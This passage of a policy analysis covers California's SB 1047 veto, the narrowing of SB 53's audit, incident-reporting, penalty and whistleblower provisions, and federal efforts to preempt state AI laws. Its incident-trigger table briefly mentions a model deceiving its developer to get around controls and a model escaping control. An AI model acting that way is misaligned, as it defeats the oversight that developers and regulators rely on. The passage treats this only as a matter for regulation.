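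Anthropic had answered the Chamber's argument in its July letter. It argued that no court would blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. A developer, however, can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate foreseeable misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This reply is persuasive for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but weaker for an open model, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Under the final bill, open developers still had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives of their models from causing critical harm, and it was unclear what care a court would expect of a company that had given up control of its model.

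The same question could arise under existing negligence law. Rejecting the bill would therefore let opponents avoid a statute that tied liability to the quality of a framework, but it would not remove liability for careless development.

### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also shows 48 Assembly votes in favor. Early reports gave different Assembly totals, with Ghaffary (2024) reporting 41 to 9 and Senator Scott Wiener's office reporting 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The totals probably differ because California legislators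 can add or change votes after a roll call if the outcome stays the same.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". Amendments that protected smaller developers had made the bill more vulnerable to this objection. The June cost test replaced the only provision that covered models trained with less computing, and the August amendments added a $10 million threshold. The replaced provision would not have fully answered Newsom, because it applied to models whose general performance was similar to that of larger ones and would have missed a small model that was dangerous only in biology.

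His second complaint was that the bill ignored whether a model worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. No amendment had addressed this, and it is hard to see how one could have. The bill attached duties to the model itself because the same model can summarize emails for one user and help another with a cyberattack, which a rule based on intended use would have missed.

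Newsom also wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology and was based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The amendments partly met this demand, because the Government Operations Agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year from 2027 to reflect technological developments and scientific literature. But the agency could not lower the $100 million minimum, so it could not have extended the bill to the small models that worried Newsom.

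In his veto message, Newsom did not object to the care standard, perjury, the attorney general's powers or developers' liability, which were the main subjects of the August bargaining. Perhaps the amendments had settled those objections before the bill reached him. Or he may have had reasons he did not state, since industry groups and members of Congress from his own party had urged him to reject the bill. The message alone is not enough to tell which. Newsom did write that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The amended bill met that demand less well than the original, because the August amendments had removed most of the financial consequences that could come before a catastrophe.

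CalChamber thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Newsom promised in his veto message to work with the legislature and outside experts on another approach. He convened a working group, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53 the following year.

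## California's SB 53 in 2025: audits are added, then removed, and definitions are narrowed

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The first version protected employees of AI companies who reported serious dangers, and it set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. It did not require developers to write a safety framework, report incidents or hire an auditor. The Senate passed this version on 28 May by 37 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

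The Assembly then rewrote the bill twice. In July it added requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and, from 2030, third-party audits. By 5 September it had removed the audits and narrowed most of the other additions. The Senate voted on the new duties only once, on 13 September, when it accepted the Assembly's text by 29 to 8.

### The working group's report and the July amendments

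After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check those disclosures.

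The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report at length. The working group argued that developers know far more about their models than anyone else and might hide what they know, as tobacco companies hid evidence that smoking causes cancer. It wanted developers to report incidents and users to be free to report them too, which would help the government learn which harms actually occur. It also noted that an employee may see a company break its own safety policy without breaking any law, so a whistleblower rule limited to illegal acts would miss some of the most useful warnings.

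The working group was wary of using simple thresholds to decide which companies to cover. It thought training compute worked best as an easy-to-apply first filter, and that lawmakers should be able to replace compute with another measure as well as adjust the threshold. It advised against generic tests of a developer's size, because a small company could build a dangerous model.

Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July. The new version would require any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework "in specific detail", a report on each new model it released, and its assessments of risks from using models internally. The developer would also have to report any critical safety incident to the attorney general within 15 days. In a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office presented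 these duties as writing companies' existing voluntary commitments into law.

The Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter a week later, with Wiener's agreement:

- Developers had to name the capability thresholds they used to judge danger and say what they would do when a model reached one.
- They had to explain their decision to release each new model. The earlier text had required this only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk, so a company could have avoided explaining itself by concluding that there was none.
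- They had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that put lives in imminent danger.
- The definition of catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

One committee amendment reduced the bill's coverage by exempting companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less, to spare startups. Anthropic had mentioned the same figure nine days earlier in a proposal for transparency rules.

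### The audit clause

From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it had substantially complied with its own safety framework, and whether any part of the framework was too unclear to judge compliance. The clarity check mattered because SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks, so a company could otherwise avoid violations by promising nothing that an outsider could measure.

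The company would have had to show the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the audit and keep the full report for five years. The attorney general would have received only a high-level summary. An auditor who broke the rules could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

Committee staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They also relied on the working group's argument that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a new technology, and that outside evaluators are more numerous, more diverse and free of commercial ties. The main objection was that few qualified auditors existed. People who commented on the working group's draft in March had also complained that standards were missing and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The staff answered that a legal requirement would help create a market for auditors, and that a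 2030 start date gave that market four years to grow.

The working group's argument supports outside checks in general better than it supports the July text's audit clause. The group had praised the idea of thousands of people testing models for dangers. Under the clause, an auditor would have compared a company's conduct with its documents and would not have had to test any models. The audits would mainly have caught companies that broke their promises, and a company that followed a weak framework could have passed every year.

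Wiener deleted the audit clause, or accepted its deletion, by 5 September. In July, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". The committee's September analysis gives no reason for the deletion beyond the "opposition concerns" it cites for all the late changes.

The final law keeps two weaker provisions on third parties. A framework must describe how the company approaches using them, and the report on each new model must summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. The July text would also have required a company to disclose how much time and access it gave an evaluator before release, whether the evaluator was independent, and whether the company had restricted what the evaluator could tell the public or the government. Under the final wording, a company can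 report that an outside firm took part without disclosing that the firm had signed a confidentiality agreement.

The audits would have begun only in 2030, so removing them changed nothing in the law's first four years, and a later legislature could still restore them in time. But supporters would now have to pass a new bill to do that, probably against the same opponents, whereas under the July text the audits would have started unless opponents passed a bill to stop them.

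### Disclosure without new liability

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework describing what it does about catastrophic risk, to follow that framework, and to be truthful about both. The bill never contained SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care or its ban on releasing dangerous models, so a company that publishes a poor framework and follows it complies with the law, even if its model later contributes to a disaster.

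AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the final text, which addresses care only in its opening findings. The legislature states there that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings explain a law's purpose and create no duty. Like SB 1047, SB 53 preserves ordinary negligence claims, and a developer cannot defeat one merely by showing it complied with the act.

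The new duties could even help such a claim. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each model can help make pathogens, but it skips the test and someone uses the model in an attack. The victims could not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. But they could use the framework in court as evidence of what the company itself considered careful.

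SB 53 left liability out partly because the working group had concentrated on transparency, reporting and outside evaluation. The group had suggested that verified disclosure might reduce companies' exposure compared with the uncertainty of "purely reactive litigation". Newsom had also asked for a law based on evidence, and disclosure produces evidence that legislators can use later. Politics probably mattered too, since liability had been central to the industry's campaign against SB 1047. In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups thanked Wiener for the change of approach, though they still opposed SB 53 unless he amended it.

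Because of this choice, the bill depended on outsiders being able to tell whether a company's disclosures were true. The audit clause therefore mattered more to SB 53 than it would have to a bill with strong liability, since a company that expects to pay for disasters has a reason to check itself.

### What changed by 5 September

The bill went onto the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file on 20 August and came off with amendments on 29 August. Members amended the text in print on 2 September and again on the floor on 5 September. The Assembly then sent the bill back to its privacy committee, whose staff listed thirteen ways the bill had become narrower since July. The staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

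The September text raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, now counting affiliates' revenue, but it also created a lower tier with no revenue test. For example, suppose three companies have each trained a frontier model and earn $50 million, $300 million and $2 billion a year. The July text exempted the $50 million company and applied all its duties to the other two. Under the final law, only the $2 billion company has all the duties. The two smaller ones must report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish a short report on each new model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

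The smaller companies' duties have little force, however, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The $300 million company gained the most from the change because it no longer needs a safety framework and faces no fine under the act for ignoring its remaining duties.

The trade groups argued throughout that the bill should select models by risk instead of developers by size, and they quoted the working group's advice to support this. A revenue test does conflict with that advice. But in their September letter, the groups overstated the bill's limits by describing it as covering frontier models "only if" a company with at least $500 million in revenue had developed them, since the lower tier covers frontier models from companies with less revenue.

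The July version of SB 53 applied a large developer's duties to all its foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), except any that the developer explained could not pose a catastrophic risk. The final law covers only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a large developer can release a smaller one without assessing it under the act.

**Who can update the thresholds.** The July text let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, with the first update due by 2027, as long as the definition stayed limited to well-resourced companies at the frontier. The trade groups objected that the attorney general lacked technical expertise and that the legislature should make such decisions. The final law instead has the Department of Technology send legislators recommendations every year. If developers learn to train equally powerful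 models with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, those models will stay outside the law until the legislature passes another bill. This makes the law less adaptable, although both Newsom and the working group had stressed adaptability.

The July definition of catastrophic risk counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version counts only harm from a single incident, so losses from many separate thefts cannot be added together to reach $1 billion. The July text also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". In the final version, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid falls outside that part of the definition. Because human hackers are the most familiar source of cyberattacks, this edit may have excluded more risk from the law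 than some of the changes that drew attention.

The September text also excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a $1 billion drop in a company's stock value would not by itself be a catastrophe.

The trade groups wanted the ban on false or misleading statements to apply only to intentional or reckless ones. The final exception is narrower than that. It covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable, so a careless falsehood still breaks the law.

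Developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the committee's staff thought the most serious risks might appear in that period. The July text required companies to publish their assessments of these risks. The final law instead requires them to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and exempts the summaries from public-records requests. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and the trade groups had worried that publication would give attackers useful details. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking the assessments, so the emergency office has to judge them without that help.

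### Penalties

The committee correctly lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million maximum had applied only to a narrow group of violations. In the table, a violation is "dangerous" if it creates a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

| Violation by a large developer | July maximum | Final maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
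| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

Between the July version and the final law, the maximum fine rose for ordinary violations, stayed the same for a first serious one and fell only for repeated serious ones. If a company knowingly withheld ten required documents without endangering anyone, the limit would have been $1 million (10 × $100,000) in July and is $10 million in the final law. If it knowingly and dangerously departed from its framework four times, the limit would have been $31 million ($1 million + 3 × $10 million) in July and is now $4 million. The final law ties each fine to the severity of the violation, so a court would probably impose far less than $1 million for a late report. The trade groups still complained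 that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and they asked for 60 days to fix violations, which the final law does not provide.

Committee staff called SB 53 much more lenient than SB 1047, and its largest fines are lower, but it is stricter with a company that ignores its paperwork. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine as soon as a large developer fails to publish a framework or violates its own. The final text of SB 1047 allowed no fine against a developer until a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

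The final September text also strengthened that duty by adding "comply with" to the July version's requirement that developers "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A company can no longer argue that it may ignore its framework in a particular case because it has implemented it in general. It can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

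The amendments sharply weakened the deterrent against repeated, dangerous violations, and removing audits made those violations harder to find. The state must now rely on employees, incident reports, companies' own documents or investigations to learn that a company has broken a promise.

### When an incident becomes reportable

The definition of a critical safety incident determines what developers must report to the state and when. The July text had five triggers, and the final law has four.

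| Event | July text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or other unauthorized access to them | Always reportable | Reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
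| Model first reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds | Reportable | Not reportable |

The July text already required some harm for a loss of control to be reportable, and the September edit only removed property damage from the harms that count. Under that trigger, a developer would no longer have to report a model that escaped its control and destroyed $200 million of data without injuring anyone.

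The change for stolen weights was much larger. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March, remove its safeguards and use it in October to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under the July text, the developer would have had to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. Under the final law, the developer has to report only after the patient has died and it has discovered that the theft led to the death. The state would lose seven months in which it could have warned hospitals or helped to find the thieves.

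The 24-hour rule does not fill this gap. It covers only critical safety incidents that put lives in immediate danger, and the theft of model weights becomes a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone, so the 24-hour deadline cannot start before then.

There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording. It covered any unauthorized access, so an engineer who opened a file without the right permission might have triggered a report. The trade groups objected to vague triggers and to deadlines that left too little time for investigation. The same definition already contained a better way to exclude the engineer while still covering theft. Legislators could have made a theft reportable if it materially increased catastrophic risk, as they did for deception.

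Dropping the threshold trigger also removed an early warning. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The July text would have required a large developer to tell the attorney general the first time its model crossed such a threshold, even if it did not plan to release the model. Under the final law, the state may still learn of this through a confidential summary of internal risks, but the company can partly set the schedule.

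### Who counts as a whistleblower

The September amendments also rewrote SB 53's whistleblower protections, an earlier version of which the Senate had passed in May.

| Question | July text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Which employees? | Anyone "who performs services for an employer", including officers | Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
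| Contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members? | Yes, if their work involved catastrophic risk | No |
| Outside firms, such as safety testers? | Developers could not use contracts to silence them | No |
| Which dangers can they report? | The developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk" | A catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety |
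| Violations of the act? | Yes | Yes |

One change strengthened the bill by extending whistleblower protection, which in the July version applied only at large developers, to every frontier developer in the final version, regardless of revenue. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

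The San Francisco Public Press examined these changes in December 2025 and reported that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when employees predict a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI. The reporters marked warnings before harm as "not protected" in a chart comparing SB 53 with other whistleblower laws.

The statute does not support this. It protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a future disaster, which can involve a weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escapes control. The reporters seem to have treated the four critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, as the list of things an employee may report. The whistleblower chapter uses that list only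 to identify the covered employees, who are people responsible for managing the *risk* of such incidents.

A safety researcher might discover, a week before a model's planned release and before anyone has been hurt, that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If she reports this to the attorney general, SB 53 protects her as long as her belief is reasonable, even if she later proves to be wrong. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported the early bill, told the reporters that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a danger would cause. The law requires only "reasonable cause" for the belief, though that standard may not reassure an employee deciding whether to risk her career.

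Her colleagues have less protection. An engineer who works on the product and learns of the same danger is not a covered employee. He can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves his right to use it for violations of the act. Because large developers must now comply with their own frameworks, a company that skips a promised test is breaking the law, and any employee can report it under section 1102.5 before anyone is harmed. If the framework never promised the test, the engineer is warning about a lawful danger, and neither provision protects him.

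Contractors have less protection than employees. According to the committee's September analysis, SB 53 does not protect third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Section 1102.5 is also written for employees. Companies often hire outsiders for this kind of testing, so the people who first discover a danger may have no protection under either law.

The severity threshold leaves another gap. If a company has committed no violation, SB 53 does not protect even a safety researcher who warns that its model could kill ten people. The Public Press made a stronger point when it compared SB 53 with aviation, railway and motor vehicle laws, which it says protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

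### Replies from Wiener and Encode

At a press event on 10 November, the Public Press asked Wiener whether the law covered concerns that employees raise before harm occurs. He answered, "I think it would be before or after", and added that before was obviously better. His answer was correct for covered employees, though the reporters took it as a sign that he did not know his own bill well. He also suggested that SB 53 might be the first law to protect reports about safety practices that are not illegal, but the transport laws already did so.

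Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower definition. He said that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that Encode took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private".

The trade-secret argument is weak against the July text, which protected disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and people within the company, but not to journalists. It also exempted employees' reports from public-records requests. The concern about unfair use is stronger, because retaliation suits are expensive and the burden of proof favors the worker once a disclosure has contributed to a dismissal. Legislators could have addressed that concern by protecting only those contractors who test for catastrophic risks, which is close to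 what the July text already did.

Two early supporters were unhappy with the result. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning", and Rosenberg said her group had wanted broad, standard protections. Both organizations were still officially listed as supporters when the legislature voted.

### Anthropic's endorsement and the final votes

Anthropic was not among the bill's registered supporters in July, but it endorsed the September text in a letter to legislators. It argued that SB 53 would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, such as publishing a framework and a report on each model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic saw a benefit in making these practices compulsory because, without a law, companies building ever more powerful models might have "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programs to compete.

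Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It approved of SB 53's exemptions for smaller companies and its use of disclosure requirements instead of technical mandates.

The argument about competition is sound, and it fits Anthropic's interests. A company that already publishes its safety work has to change little to comply, while a rival that publishes nothing has to catch up. The same argument would have supported the audits, because a careful company loses its advantage if rivals can break their promises undetected. An endorsement from a regulated company is weak evidence of how strict a bill is, though this one suggests that at least one leading developer found the requirements workable.

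The privacy committee approved the final text on 11 September by 12 to 1, and the Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the staff summary for the Senate's last vote, may have given some senators an outdated picture of the bill. It describes the new reporting system correctly but reprints an older statement from Wiener's office and an older letter from supporters, both of which describe the attorney general as still able to adjust the bill's coverage. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

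### Who asked for the September edits

The best public evidence is a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. Many of their requests match later changes. The groups objected to the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", to the clause on assisting a cyberattack and to the requirement for specific detail in frameworks, and later amendments removed all three. They asked for exemptions for publicly available information and for harm to which a model did not materially contribute, and the bill gained both. They also asked to let companies use model cards, the documents that developers already publish with new models, instead of a separate report, and the final law allows this.

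The trade groups also asked for more time to investigate incidents, broader rights to redact documents and a clear rule that a developer is not responsible for changes that other companies make to its model, but did not get them. In September, they still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

The letter does not explain some of the most important edits. The trade groups wrote it on 12 July, four days before the committee added the audits, so it cannot show who wanted the audits removed. The groups opposed any test based on a developer's size, so they probably did not propose the $500 million threshold. They asked the legislature not to classify contractors as employees, but suggested protecting both groups under a new term, "covered person". The September text adopted a similar term, "covered employee", but dropped contractors.

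Gandhi told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do to them, but he named no companies. Wiener's staff acknowledged that they had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group, before the vote, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic had also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm. The Public Press also cited a Politico report that Wiener had written to several AI companies in July to ask for suggestions. None of these accounts links a company to a particular clause. When asked about the late changes soon after the bill passed, Wiener said he could not recall the details.

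Cost to the state may explain some of the amendments. The Department of Justice had estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the bill, and could not absorb the expense. Moving incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services removed part of that work. But according to the floor analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the emergency office's own costs could be in "the low millions of dollars annually", so the move did not clearly save the state money. Cost to the state also does not explain the loss of the audits, since developers would have hired the auditors and the state would have received only a summary.

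## Congress in 2025: attempts to override state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, while California's legislature was rewriting SB 53, Congress considered a clause that would have stopped the state from enforcing it. The clause did not name SB 53 or any other state law, and did not need to, because the US Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state ones. If Congress forbids states to enforce a certain type of law, every law of that type stays on the books unchanged, but a company can ignore it and a court will dismiss the state's suit to collect a fine.

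Congress can attach such a clause to an unrelated bill as a rider. This one was in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the center of President Trump's agenda. According to Tuquero (2025), the clause was 450 words long.

### The House text

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the clause, quotes the House Energy and Commerce Committee's version, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, and general laws that treated AI like other technology that does a comparable job.

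The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, after late edits to the clause. The law firm DLA Piper quotes the edited ban as applying to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the House had also exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

No state had a frontier-model safety law in force at the time. If the clause had become law with the rest of the bill on 4 July 2025, it would have lasted until July 2035. California could still have passed SB 53, but the attorney general could not have fined a developer for failing to publish or follow a safety framework. SB 53's fines are civil, so the exemption for criminal penalties would not have covered them. Even if Wiener had kept the audits that were due to start in 2030, the state could not have enforced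 them until July 2035, more than five years later.

Some state rules would have survived. An injured person could probably still have brought an ordinary negligence claim, since negligence law applies to every kind of product and business. California could have built CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster, because building one doesn't restrict anyone. SB 53's whistleblower protections also had a fair chance of surviving, because they mainly regulate how employers treat their staff, rather than models.

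The edits would also have had some odd effects. The original SB 1047 required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Because perjury is a crime, that duty might have survived a clause that suspended the bill's civil fines. States that wanted enforceable rules would therefore have had a reason to write harsher ones. A model that a company uses only internally has arguably not "entered into interstate commerce", so California might also have kept some power over models before their release, though developers would surely have contested it.

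### Broadband money and the Senate's budget rules

Republican leaders were using reconciliation to pass the package, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most other bills. But the Byrd rule lets any senator object to provisions that have no effect on federal spending or revenue, or only an incidental one. A flat ban on state regulation has no obvious budgetary effect. The campaign document *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* shows that the House had placed the ban in the same section as a $500 million appropriation for modernizing federal computer systems. The ban did not depend on that money, however. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who favored a single national rule, told reporters he was unsure whether the ban could get through Senate procedure, according to Fortune (2025).

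The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released a different version on 5 June. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, it linked the ten-year pause to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet service. The committee kept the House's phrase "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" but applied it only to states that took the new money. Making the clause a condition on a grant gave it a budgetary effect, and the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, let it stay in the bill.

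Under this text, a state that refused the money could enforce all of its AI laws, while one that accepted it would lose roughly what it would have lost under the House bill.

That choice would have been harder for states if the condition also covered broadband grants they already expected, and senators disagreed about whether it did. Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which California could easily have given up to keep its AI laws. Its share of the existing program was far larger, at $1.4 billion according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans opposed the clause partly because it put these popular grants at risk. Others opposed it because they thought their own states had good AI laws.

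### The compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the Senate text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, this version cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and the use of a person's name, image or voice. A law on one of these subjects was exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

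Those four words could have undone much of the exemption. Almost any rule burdens the company that has to follow it, so a developer could have challenged each child-safety law as an undue burden and left the state to defend it in court. The exemption did not cover frontier-model safety, so duties like SB 53's would have been unenforceable until July 2030 in any state that took the money.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal during the Senate's long session of votes on amendments. According to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, she then joined Democrats on an amendment to delete the whole clause. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, co-sponsored it. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against. All duties under state AI laws therefore survived,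 and a week later Wiener added requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports to SB 53.

The margin makes the Senate look more united than it was. After the compromise failed, Cruz voted to delete his own clause, as did other senators who had been ready to accept some version of it. But opposition outside the Senate was broad. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. The Republican governors had little reason to defend California's laws and were defending those of their own states.

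### The defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again in November, this time with the annual defense authorization bill. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were considering adding preemption to it. Trump urged Congress to put a single federal standard in the bill or pass one separately.

The defense bill does not go through reconciliation, so the ban's sponsors did not need to attach it to a grant and could have returned to a direct prohibition like the House's. But unlike the budget bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have needed Democratic support. Leaders bargained in private and never introduced a clause, so the public could not tell which state duties it would have spared. Members of both parties objected. In early December Scalise said leaders would look for another bill, and Congress passed the defense authorization without preempting state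 AI laws.

### What an executive order can do

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls on the administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until one exists, it tells federal officials to act against the state laws they consider most onerous:

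- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force with no other job than challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of onerous state laws within 90 days.
- Commerce must also declare states with listed laws "ineligible for non-deployment funds, to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These are the BEAD funds left over after states have paid for building networks.
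- Other agencies must consider whether they can require states that want discretionary grants to promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

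Unlike a statute, an executive order instructs federal officials and does not bind states, companies or courts. If the House's moratorium had become law, a developer sued by California for never publishing a safety framework could have cited the statute to get the case dismissed. Trump's order gives the developer no new defense. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) says many news reports missed this, and criticizes headlines that said Trump had blocked the laws himself.

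Each of the order's methods depends on the courts or Congress. The task force has to persuade a judge, one law at a time, that a state has violated the Constitution or an existing federal rule. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only if Congress has allowed those conditions. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told a House hearing in June 2026 that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Agencies can sometimes override state law through regulation, but only with authority from Congress.

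Most of the order's stated objections do not apply to frontier-model safety laws. SB 53 does not require a model to change its answers, so the FTC's argument about truthful outputs would not apply to it. The more serious threat is the order's instruction to Commerce to list laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, because SB 53 requires little besides publishing and reporting. The FCC's standard could also displace these duties, but the FCC's deadline to start work is 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, so a delay at Commerce also delays the FCC.

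The order excludes state laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI from the preemption that White House advisers are to propose to Congress. These exclusions do not limit the task force or the funding conditions.

### Lawsuits and funding decisions since the order

The Justice Department first went to court in Colorado, whose AI law is the only one the order singles out. That law concerned discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block it, and the department moved to join the suit on 24 April 2026. The department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Axios could not establish whether the intervention was the task force's work (*Justice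 Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for now, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues. By July its legislature had repealed the disputed provision, Stateline reported. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025, before the order.

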